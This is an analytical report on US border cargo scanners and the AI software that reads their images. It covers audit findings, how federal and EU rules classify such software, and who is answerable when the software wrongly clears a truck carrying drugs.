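Four members of Congress, two from each party, requested the review that GAO published in September 2025. They asked about the scanners' effectiveness as well as their installation. GAO compared CBP's methods for assessing performance with government guidance. Under Department of Homeland Security (DHS) guidance, a program must report every year on its key performance parameters, which are the requirements a system must meet to fulfill its basic purpose.

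CBP set three parameters in 2015 but had reported on only one, the share of time that scanners are available. Officials who had joined the program after 2015 could not explain the other two, which covered inspections of high-risk and targeted cargo. They said the meaning of "high-risk" could change over time and differ between land ports and seaports.

GAO recommended that CBP define all its parameters and report on them, and DHS agreed. According to GAO's recommendation tracker, officials said in January 2026 that CBP had replaced the two parameters nobody could define with mean downtime and mean time between failures. In June GAO reviewed four maintenance contracts and a draft for the next purchase of large scanners. All of them included the new measures, and GAO has closed the recommendation as implemented.

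All three parameters now measure whether the machines are running. If "time between failures" means running time, the two new ones even determine the old one, leaving planned maintenance aside:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + downtime)

A scanner is available 95 percent of the time whether it runs for 19 days and then takes one day to repair, or runs for 190 days and then takes ten. The new measures distinguish these two cases, which is useful to a port manager. But a scanner could meet all three targets even if its analysts and software missed all the contraband that went through it.

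GAO says the measures will help assure CBP that the scanners are "working as intended", but they can only assure it that the scanners are switched on and producing images. The discarded parameters were not detection rates either, but a properly defined inspection rate would have shown whether trucks CBP considered high-risk were leaving uninspected.

GAO understandably closed the recommendation, since it had asked for defined measures and CBP supplied them. Auditors usually hold an agency to written standards and its own targets, so if neither includes a detection rate, they can easily overlook its absence.

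The contracts have the same gap. Maintenance contractors must keep each scanner installed ahead of the booths available 96 percent of the time over 30 days, and they can face penalties if they fall short. To write a similar clause for a software supplier, CBP would need a detection rate measured by someone other than the supplier. CBP's April 2026 request to companies asked for performance figures, but the companies themselves would provide them.

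### Audits of equipment and of selection

DHS's inspector general has audited the scanners at least twice since 2020. The first audit found that CBP had several plans but no comprehensive strategy for meeting its need for large scanners (DHS OIG, 2020). According to the title of the second audit, from June 2025, CBP risked missing contraband.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, that second audit recommended that CBP plan how to install its scanners, hold vendors accountable for slow repairs, record scanner use and downtime accurately, and record the reason for each interruption. CBP accepted all four recommendations. They should reduce the number of vehicles that nobody scans, but they don't require CBP to find out how often it misreads scans.

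Better records would still help anyone who later tried to measure missed detections. The inspector general found that the scanners could produce data that did not match a port's official traffic, according to FedScoop. An agency cannot work out what share of scanned vehicles it wrongly cleared without knowing how many it scanned.

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances, reported in 2021 that member states were choosing imports for customs checks in different ways. A dishonest importer could therefore bring goods in where checks were lightest. The audit concerned lost duty more than contraband, but the same weakness would matter for both.

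### What Congress has asked

In January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the scanners. Its chairman, Michael Guest, blamed the low scanning rates partly on poor planning and mismanagement but said the technology had "a proven track record", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *CBP, GAO Testify on Non-Intrusive Inspection Technology Implementation at Ports of Entry* (2026). GAO's witness, Hilary Benedict, described planning, cost and schedule as obstacles to scanning everything. In the exchanges that the committee published, members asked how Congress could help beyond providing money and which new technologies CBP was trying.

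Neither Benedict nor Sabatino, who testified for CBP, gave a detection rate in written testimony. Sabatino relied on scans and seizures instead.

Senator Maggie Hassan followed up in June with a letter to CBP's commissioner, having received no answer to questions she sent after a Senate hearing in February. She asked ten questions, about plans for three busy crossings, when CBP will scan everything, current scanning rates, idle equipment, staffing, and the transfer of some duties from another DHS office. She wanted answers by July 7. CBP does not appear to have published a reply, but what it told GAO that month about crossings without scanners answers part of her first three questions.

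Her seventh question, which comes closest to addressing detection, asks what share of drug seizures at land ports involved the scanners in each of the last five years. The answer would show how much CBP's seizures depend on scanning, but not what CBP missed.

A slightly different question would reveal much more: of the loads that officers found in scanned vehicles, how many were in vehicles whose scans an analyst had read as clean? Suppose officers found 100 loads in scanned cars, and 30 of them were in cars that an analyst had read as clean but that a dog or an officer found suspicious. Then analysts detected at most 70 percent of the loads in scanned cars, provided that officers found everything in the cars that analysts flagged. CBP might struggle to answer, because many of its older image viewers cannot attach the analyst's decision to the scan.

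The US Code requires DHS to publish an estimate of uncaught infractions in cargo, which DHS has yet to do. Congress could hold DHS to this requirement, but neither Hassan's letter nor the committee's account of the hearing mentions it.

### When American rules treat AI as "high-impact"

Separate rules cover the software. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies should use AI. It puts the strictest duties on "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, as quoted in FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

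Agencies have to test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it for harm. They also have to train staff, build in fail-safes, offer a way to appeal, and let users give feedback. If a system did not meet these minimum practices by April 3, 2026, the agency was supposed to stop using it. Pilot programs of limited scale and duration are exempt, though agencies should still follow the practices where practical.

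The memorandum presumes that some kinds of use are high-impact, including many in law enforcement. Agency officials can override the presumption if they decide a tool does not meet the definition. DHS's January 2026 inventory of AI uses listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not. Another 46 were presumed high-impact until officials decided otherwise, many of them at CBP and at Immigration and Customs Enforcement. For most of the 46, DHS reasoned that the tool only supports a decision and is not a principal basis for it.

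CBP also has its own AI directive, dated September 2025. A published summary of DHS's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Artificial Intelligence Use and Reporting* (2025) describes rules for reviewing, approving, tracking and monitoring AI from planning to retirement. The rules require impact assessments for systems that affect civil rights, safety or access to services.

These rules involve less outside checking than they might seem to. OMB writes the definition, but DHS decides which of its own tools meet it. The *Glossary* of a website about the inventory lists fields for independent review and for continued monitoring of accuracy. Outsiders have to judge the tools from what DHS enters in the inventory.

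In July, more than three months after OMB's deadline, DHS posted an update that filled in most of the missing information about safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that CBP also downgraded an identity-checking app for travelers from high-impact, gave no justification, and erased its earlier entries about managing the app's risks. A downgrade can therefore remove the information needed to judge whether it was right.

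### Would cargo software count as high-impact?

CBP is a heavy user of AI, with 83 entries in the 2025 inventory, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Press coverage of the inventory has focused mostly on tools used on people, such as face recognition, and FedScoop's two articles do not give a classification for software that reads cargo scans. The definition gives some idea of how arguments over that classification would go.

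If an analyst reads every scan and also sees the software's result, DHS could reasonably say that the analyst's reading is the principal basis for a search or release. MeriTalk's *CBP Seeks AI/ML Tools to Speed Border Image Analysis* reports that CBP, in its 2026 request to companies, described AI as a supporting tool with a human in the loop. DHS has used similar reasoning to exempt other tools.

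DHS (2023) described to Congress a first-line review by software, which could mean that analysts open only the scans that the software flags. If so, the decision to release an unflagged truck depends heavily on the software's result, unless something else raises suspicion.

OMB's phrase "*a* principal basis" allows for more than one, so the scan can qualify even if, as DHS could reply, the booth officer still makes the decision using the documents and the driver's answers. The documents show what the driver claims to be carrying, but only the scan provides evidence of what is in the trailer. A machine-first system should therefore count as high-impact if a wrong release can significantly affect safety, as releasing a truck carrying explosives or fentanyl clearly could.

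The same software could move from one category to the other when a port changes who reads the scans. An inventory entry written while analysts read every scan would be out of date as soon as they stopped doing so. CBP should review the classification whenever it raises the minimum score for an analyst to open an image, even if the code hasn't changed.

Past practice suggests that DHS might resist. An analysis on the legal website Just Security criticized DHS for leaving some tools out of the stricter category of an earlier inventory because a person reviewed their output. The analysis argued that people tend to defer to automated results. In a machine-first system, a simpler objection is that no person reviews unflagged scans.

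New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that at least 58 project descriptions in an earlier version of the inventory mentioned automation. DHS listed only one project as significantly affecting rights or safety without human intervention.

### Where the EU's AI Act draws the line

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses in an annex, but none of the entries on border control or law enforcement describes software that looks for contraband in cargo. The border control entries cover lie detectors, software that assesses the risk posed by a person who enters or wants to enter, tools for examining asylum and visa applications, and systems that detect, recognize or identify people. The law enforcement entries also concern people, or the reliability of evidence in criminal cases.

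Under Recital 59 in the Act's preamble, AI meant specifically for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement AI. A search for smuggled heroin may be more than an administrative matter, so the recital may not apply to it. The annex matters more, and it leaves out ordinary cargo-image software whether or not the search is part of a criminal investigation.

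Under these rules, a program that scores the driver could be high-risk, while one that scores the trailer is not. Software that searches a scan for people hidden among the goods might also be high-risk, because it detects people for border control. The same scanner could therefore run one algorithm that is subject to strict duties and another that is subject to almost none.

Those duties would help with missed detections. Suppliers must state how accurate their high-risk systems are, keep logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act names automation bias as something overseers should be aware of. Agencies that use the systems must monitor how they work. But a supplier could choose a flattering measure, such as the share of all images classified correctly, unless the agency insisted on a detection rate.

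The 2024 text set August 2, 2026, as the start date for the duties on uses listed in the annex, and gave public authorities until August 2030 for systems already in service. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the 2026 date to December 2027 at the latest. Cargo software is not listed in the annex, so the duties do not apply to it under either timetable. A customs service can still adopt the same practices voluntarily or write them into its contracts.

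### A miss has no complainant

Rules on government AI mostly grew out of concern for people whom a system wrongly accuses, excludes or watches. At a border, that person is a driver held for a two-hour search of a truck carrying no contraband. The driver and the importer waiting for the goods both know what happened, and either can complain to the port, a member of Congress or a court.

Missed detections rarely lead to complaints. A smuggler who gets through has no reason to complain, and other drivers don't know what was in the truck. People whom the contraband later harms have a real grievance, but they will rarely know which truck brought it or that an agency scanned it. The pressure on an agency therefore comes mainly from people who object to being stopped. A port that raises its threshold for flagging vehicles will receive fewer complaints even as it misses more contraband.

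General duties to test and monitor a system arguably cover both kinds of error. OMB's definition refers to safety as well as rights, and an agency cannot properly test detection software without checking what it misses. Monitoring in the DHS inventory also covers more than civil liberties. FedScoop reports that one app's unfinished safeguards include a protocol to alert the agency to adverse effects on security as well as privacy violations.

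The table applies OMB's required practices to the two kinds of error.

| Practice | Truck wrongly flagged | Contraband missed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Shows false alarms if the tests include ordinary loads | Shows misses if the tests include realistic contraband |
| Impact assessment | Can cover delay, damage and unfair searches | Can cover harm to the public |
| Monitoring in use | Every search that finds nothing leaves a record | Leaves a record only if someone checks cleared vehicles |
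| Feedback from users | Officers know that the search found nothing | Officers usually have nothing to report |
| Appeals | The driver or importer can use them | Nobody is likely to use them |

Under the rules, testing and impact assessments can address missed detections as well as false alarms. Only the right of appeal doesn't help with missed detections. But monitoring depends on errors being discovered, and at a port, false alarms are discovered far more often than missed detections.

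The invented example of 10,000 trucks shows how this could mislead an agency that is following the rules. Suppose the agency logs every error it learns about. At the original threshold, the log contains 200 false alarms and neither of the two misses. After the agency raises the threshold, the log contains 40 false alarms and none of the five misses. Recorded errors have fallen by 80 percent, while misses have more than doubled. The agency could submit this log, in which every entry is accurate, as evidence of careful monitoring.

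Privacy reviews also focus on protecting the people whose data a system holds, so a program could pass one while missing most of the contraband it scanned. The pilot of CBP's detection algorithms went through a privacy threshold analysis in 2022, which DHS uses to decide whether a system needs a fuller privacy review. FedScoop reported that DHS made the analysis public only later.

OMB could fix much of this with a one-sentence requirement that any agency using AI to clear people or goods check a random sample of what the AI cleared. Agencies would then have to look for the errors that nobody reports. Without this requirement, a conscientious agency will probably test for misses before it buys the software but lose track of them once the software is in use.

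### Why agencies keep detection rates secret

An agency that measures its misses may still refuse to publish the results. DHS kept CBP's interception rate and covert test results out of GAO's 2019 public report.

Detailed results should stay secret, particularly those that would show where screening is weakest or what it tends to miss. The main reason is that smugglers could use them to choose a crossing, a type of vehicle or a way of packing their goods. A low detection rate might also encourage people who would otherwise not try.

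The case for keeping detection rates secret is weaker for a single national figure. A rate of 80 percent could mean that every port detects 80 percent, or that half the contraband goes through ports that detect 95 percent and half through ports that detect 65 percent. A smuggler could not tell from the figure which ports to avoid. GAO has already published a list of the southwest border crossings where CBP plans no scanners for cars, along with the traffic at each. That list is probably more useful to a smuggler than a national average would be.

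Secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment and possible budget cuts when detection rates are low. Outsiders cannot tell whether an agency is withholding its detection rate for that reason or to keep it from smugglers. If agencies published only their good results, people would soon assume that unpublished results were bad. Requiring every agency to publish the same few facts each year would avoid that problem.

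Auditors can get around some of this. GAO's staff can examine sensitive figures, give Congress a restricted report and publish a version without them. The 2019 audit shows that this can work, because the public version reported that CBP's target for the interception rate was too easy while giving smugglers almost no useful information.

A confidential audit is limited because the public has to trust the auditor's judgment and the auditor can examine only figures that exist. CBP's random searches at land ports have been suspended since 2020, so even an auditor with full access would find no recent interception rate based on them.

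Once an agency has measured its miss rate, it could keep the number secret and still disclose when it last measured it, how many cleared vehicles it searched, whether the rate rose or fell by more than chance would explain, and whether it met its target. An auditor who had seen the figures could confirm the disclosure. If the last measurement were six years old, for example, Congress could ask why without knowing the rate.

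## What is an officer answerable for when the machine cleared the vehicle?

Auditors judge an agency by its totals and procedures, but when police find drugs in a particular truck, people want to know who let it in. No published court case or disciplinary ruling appears to concern a vehicle that image-analysis software wrongly cleared. The closest guidance comes from customs services' rules for their officers, cases in which people read the scans, and arguments about automation in other fields.

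Suppose the truck bringing machine parts from Mexico crosses at a port where software reads the scans first. The software scores the truck's scan at 31 out of 100, below the port's threshold of 40, so no analyst opens the image. The booth officer sees "no anomaly", checks the papers, asks the driver a few questions and lets the truck go. Three weeks later, police find methamphetamine that was in the trailer when it crossed.

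### Five people and one truck

A fair starting point is that people answer for what they knew, or should have known, and could have changed.

| Person | What they knew | What they could change | What record may exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image analyst | Nothing, because the image stayed closed | Nothing about this truck | A log showing that nobody opened the image |
| Booth officer | "No anomaly", the documents and the driver's answers | Whether to send the truck to secondary inspection | The crossing record and any lookout |
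| Port manager | How many images the analysts could read, and perhaps how much a threshold of 40 would miss | The threshold and the shifts | A dated decision, with reasons |
| Supplier | Where the software did badly in tests | The software, and what the agency heard about its weaknesses | Test reports and the contract |
| Approving official | What the manager, testers and supplier reported | Whether software may clear a scan alone | The approval and the impact assessment |

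The analyst in this example has nothing to answer for. An analyst who opened the image but had only 20 seconds for it would be harder to judge. Investigators could repeat the blind test with other analysts, giving them 20 seconds per image and then two minutes. If most miss the drugs in 20 seconds but find them in two minutes, the main fault lies with whoever set the pace.

The booth officer will probably be suspected first, as the last person who could have stopped the truck. But relying on "no anomaly" was reasonable if the officer believed a colleague had looked at the scan. The officer should still answer for ignoring a lookout or an implausible story.

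One miss doesn't prove that the manager chose a bad threshold, since any workable threshold lets some contraband through. The manager's responsibility depends on how they chose it. If they knew that a threshold of 30 would catch more and requested the analysts needed to use it, responsibility passes to the superiors who refused the request. The manager remains responsible if they never asked how much the software missed.

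Suppliers can play a large part in running a system. In Lithuania, Novian developed the software for DIRVA, configured it and provided technical support, according to the WTO. A supplier can't know everything that will pass through a port, but it should answer for weaknesses it found and did not disclose, and for updates that changed the scores without warning.

The approving official, who never saw the truck, decided that trucks like it could enter without anyone looking at their scans. That official is most answerable if nobody had measured what the software would miss.

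### What officers may do after a clear result

Pakistan has unusually explicit rules on this. The Federal Board of Revenue's *Non-Intrusive Inspection (NII) Protocol* (2025) applies to customs staff at every container scanner in the country, though the board is introducing it in phases. Software compares each scan with a library of images and highlights discrepancies. Customs officials in a control room then decide whether the scan matches the declaration. If it does, the result is "Green" and staff may not search the container unless someone later confirms a major discrepancy or there is a specific intelligence order. Examination staff can't open a container "based on suspicion alone". A regional center can overrule the control room and order a search.

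Such a rule spares importers pointless searches. It also limits corruption, because an officer who can open any container on a hunch can also demand money not to. But under the rule, an officer who feels uneasy about a Green container has no power to open it, and so can't fairly be blamed for releasing it. The responsibility belongs to the control room, the regional center and the people who wrote the rule.

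The protocol requires much fuller records when an analyst suspects a problem than when the analyst clears a scan. An analyst who reports a mismatch must mark the anomaly on the image and describe it, and body cameras record the search that follows. An analyst who reports a match has no similar duty to explain it. But the board keeps routine images for at least three years, and those linked to a mismatch, seizure or court case for at least seven, so investigators could go back to a scan long after the container left.

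Pakistan also picks a small share of low-risk consignments at random for scanning, partly to test its risk-targeting system. If one of these scans looks clean, the ban on searching Green containers still applies. The random scans can therefore reveal mistakes in targeting, but not contraband that both the software and the analyst missed.

CBP's booth officers have more freedom, because they can send a truck to secondary inspection whatever the scan result. They therefore have more to answer for, though only for what they can notice from the booth. In practice, however, if accepting a clear result takes one click and challenging it takes a written explanation and a supervisor's signature, most officers with a line of trucks waiting will accept it.

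### What a log of misses can establish

Australia's Department of Home Affairs (2016) released a log of more than 100 missed and nearly missed detections that its customs service recorded between mid-2012 and mid-2015. Most involved mail and air cargo. Three of the cases show how differently responsibility can be assigned.

In October 2014, an officer X-rayed an air cargo consignment that was under an alert and saw nothing unusual. The rules also required a physical examination, but the officer skipped it. The officer then closed the job in one computer system but forgot to close it in another, so the consignment came up for examination the next day, and staff found ephedrine. The officer was clearly answerable despite the clean X-ray, having broken a rule that was easy to follow.

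In June 2015, cocaine got through in a parcel that staff had X-rayed. Three officers were on duty, and none remembered it. Unless the system recorded who viewed each image, investigators could not tell which of the three had cleared the parcel, or whether anyone had examined its image.

In the third case, an alert on an address seems to have lapsed over the Christmas break, and a suspect consignment reached its recipient. The main failure was how someone managed the alert.

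About two-thirds of the case titles begin with "UNKNOWN". In most of the others, the department blacked out that part of the title, and several of those cases describe the conduct of one particular officer. This suggests that the service often could not say who was responsible. The released log lists no penalties.

### Does blame fall on the nearest person?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a highly automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest operator, even one who had little control over it. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and protecting the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

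One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early headlines blamed human error, and the operators did make serious mistakes, including shutting off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish also points to an American aviation rule that makes the pilot "directly responsible" for an aircraft, although software controls it for most of a typical flight. A rule that a border officer always makes the final decision could likewise make the officer responsible for a vehicle that the machine cleared.

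A Philippine case in which people read the scans partly fits this argument. In July 2018 two X-ray inspectors at Manila's container port cleared four magnetic lifters, a type of industrial machine, because the scans matched the declaration. The lifters later turned up in a warehouse, cut open and empty, and investigators suspected they had held methamphetamine worth 6.8 billion pesos. In October the customs bureau took the two inspectors off duty for 30 days, according to the news site Rappler. The commissioner said the inspectors had overlooked two "components" in the image that should have made them suspicious. He also said the lifters had probably been empty, and that officers would not have cut them open even if they had searched the container.

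Officials disagreed about what the inspectors should have done. According to Rappler, a former head of the X-ray unit testified that a well-trained operator would have asked for a physical examination, but she cited no written rule. Other officials said the bureau reserved such examinations for scans that did not match the declaration.

Prosecutors asked the Ombudsman, who investigates public officials, to look into the conduct of others besides the inspectors, including the head of the X-ray unit and Manila's dismissed district collector, according to the Inquirer's *DOJ files charges vs Fajardo, Acierto, 6 others*. They also wanted an investigation of whether the commissioner and others had failed to punish those responsible. But nobody ever found drugs in these four lifters, and prosecutors concluded that suspicion was not proof, Rappler reported. The two inspectors had lost a month's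 duty, though there may have been no drugs for them to miss.

Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly just after a well-publicized accident. Her contrasting case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators largely escaped blame because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Border misses also tend to surface late, which could protect officers if the agency still has the records. But Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, and a court or disciplinary board may decide differently.

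Philippine authorities have also acted against people who controlled the systems. The Ombudsman dismissed a customs police official for failing to enter an importer as high-risk in the bureau's risk management system, according to Rappler. That importer's shipment of plastic resin turned out to contain 276 kilograms of methamphetamine. Another official lost his job partly for letting containers skip X-rays, according to the Inquirer's *Ombudsman orders dismissal of 7 Customs officials*. Investigators at the Office of the Ombudsman recommended criminal charges against a former commissioner and the head of his risk management office over an earlier shipment worth 6.4 billion pesos.

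An officer who pleads overwork may get little sympathy. In Pakistan, customs penalized a shift supervisor after a passenger carrying contraband walked through the "nothing to declare" channel, according to Business Recorder's *Green channel violation*. The supervisor argued that nobody could check every passenger, but according to the ruling, he had been standing near this one. An analyst with 20 seconds per image could be faulted in the same way, because the image was on the screen in front of them.

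### Is a human check worth having?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, goes further than Elish. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green says most research suggests that people can't reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that requiring them to do so therefore makes a faulty tool look safe, and moves the blame from the leaders and vendors who chose the design to the staff who use it.

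His example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after a false face-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Green also observes that agencies can praise an algorithm's precision when they promote it and call it only a second opinion when someone objects. American officials have described cargo software both ways, as a first-line review in 2023 and as a supporting tool in 2026. CBP's plans may have changed, but approving the software as a supporting tool would not justify using it for first-line review.

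Green's leading examples are judges and police, who at least see the algorithm's advice before they decide. His objection is stronger when no analyst opens the image, because nobody is in a position to correct the software. He also argues that agencies adopt algorithms because they outperform people, then ask those same people to check them. This argument is weaker at a border, because China Customs rates its software only about level with a fairly junior officer, and a booth officer can also use evidence the software never had, such as the driver's answers.

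A trained officer with authority, time and feedback does catch some mistakes, which is the main reply to Green. In the airport experiments, screeners found most of the recognizable bombs that the software had not marked, but few in the hardest condition. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also accepts that people may do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's.

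In the earlier example of software and analysts who struggle with the same loads, the analyst caught seven of the software's 20 misses, which is a good reason to keep the analyst. But an official who assumed that the software's and the analyst's errors were independent would have expected the analyst to catch 16. That overestimate of nine is the false sense of security that Green describes.

An officer can add real protection, but the agency has to supply the authority, time and feedback. A rule requiring an officer guarantees very little on its own. Pakistan's examination staff lack the authority to open a Green container, an analyst with 20 seconds lacks the time, and officers almost everywhere lack feedback on what they missed.

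Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their human checks work, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm. Customs services would object to publishing detection rates, but an auditor could examine the figures in confidence. Green also argues that an agency should stop using an algorithm that is too unreliable to run without frequent human correction. That rule makes much more sense for cargo software that replaces the analyst than for software that works alongside an analyst who reads every scan. In the second case it goes too far, since even a mediocre program may flag something the analyst missed.

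### Bribery and the control of settings

A corrupt officer can let drugs through even when the software works. China Customs argues that using the same algorithms everywhere leaves officers less discretion to abuse, and an American case supports this up to a point. A CBP officer at San Ysidro took bribes to let vehicles carrying drugs through his lane. In February 2022 an alert on one of them forced a search, and officers seized 222 pounds of methamphetamine, the Associated Press reported. The bribed officer could not prevent the search. But he let in the vehicle directly behind the first, which was from the same trafficking organization and carried more than 200 pounds of drugs, according to ICE. He later received a 23-year prison sentence.

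Software might have stopped both vehicles if it had flagged them and the booth officer could not cancel the resulting search. If it had flagged neither, the bribed officer could have let them through just by doing his job badly. Reading scans far from the port also helps, because smugglers then have to corrupt someone besides the booth officer. At the Tecate crossing in California, another CBP officer gave traffickers his duty schedules and lane assignments so that they could choose his lane, according to HSToday's *Ex-CBP Officer Sentenced for Opening His Inspection Lane to Cartel Drug Smugglers*.

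Automation also gives smugglers new people to bribe. Someone who can suspend an algorithm or raise a threshold can remotely affect every truck the port scans, while a booth officer can wave through only the trucks in one lane during one shift. China lets regional customs offices choose and adjust algorithms within national requirements, and it has 42 customs districts, according to the World Customs Organization.

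No public case of this kind seems to exist, but access to customs systems is already valuable to smugglers. Dutch prosecutors suspect a Rotterdam officer of using his own login to release a container that was still at sea, according to NL Times' *Arrested customs officer linked to second suspected drug transport*. Australian police have charged a border force supervisor who allegedly searched official systems to learn whether parcels were due for examination, according to ABC's *Australian Border Force employee charged for conspiracy to smuggle drugs* (2025). In the Manila case, ABS-CBN's *'X-ray machines do not lie'* reported an unproven claim by the former head of the X-ray unit that insiders darkened images to hide what was in containers.

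Settings should be easier to police than thousands of separate decisions in booths, because there are fewer changes to check and each can leave a record. The Rotterdam officer's login is part of the evidence against him. An agency can require a second person to approve every change and someone outside the port to review the log. It can also rerun stored scans with the old settings. If the old threshold would have flagged 200 of a day's trucks and the new one flagged 60, the reviewer can check whether one importer appears suspiciously often among the other 140. The log needs to include the reason for each change, because otherwise the entry looks the same whether a manager raised the threshold to shorten the line or to help a smuggler.

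### What to ask before relying on a clear result

A civil servant should be able to answer these questions about any system that clears vehicles:

- **Did a person look at the scan, and for how long?** The booth officer needs to know this to judge how far to trust "no anomaly".
- **Can an officer who doubts a clear result order a search?** If not, as in Pakistan, the people who made the rule should answer for what it lets through.
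- **How many of the software's misses do our own staff catch?** Until someone has measured this on the port's traffic, Green's objection stands.
- **Who chose the threshold, and how many misses did they expect?** Without a dated answer, nobody can tell a reasonable decision from a careless one.
- **Which weaknesses did the supplier disclose, and what has changed since?** A supplier can answer only for what the agency can show that it knew or altered.
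- **Who can change the settings, and who outside the port checks the changes?** A bribe to that person could be worth far more than one to a booth officer.
- **If police find a load next year, can we retrieve the scan, its score, the software version and the name of anyone who viewed it?** Three Australian officers could not remember a parcel, and an analyst's memory of one truck will be no better.
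- **Will investigators examine the settings and staffing before they discipline anyone?** In Manila, the two inspectors came off duty before anyone had established that there was a miss.
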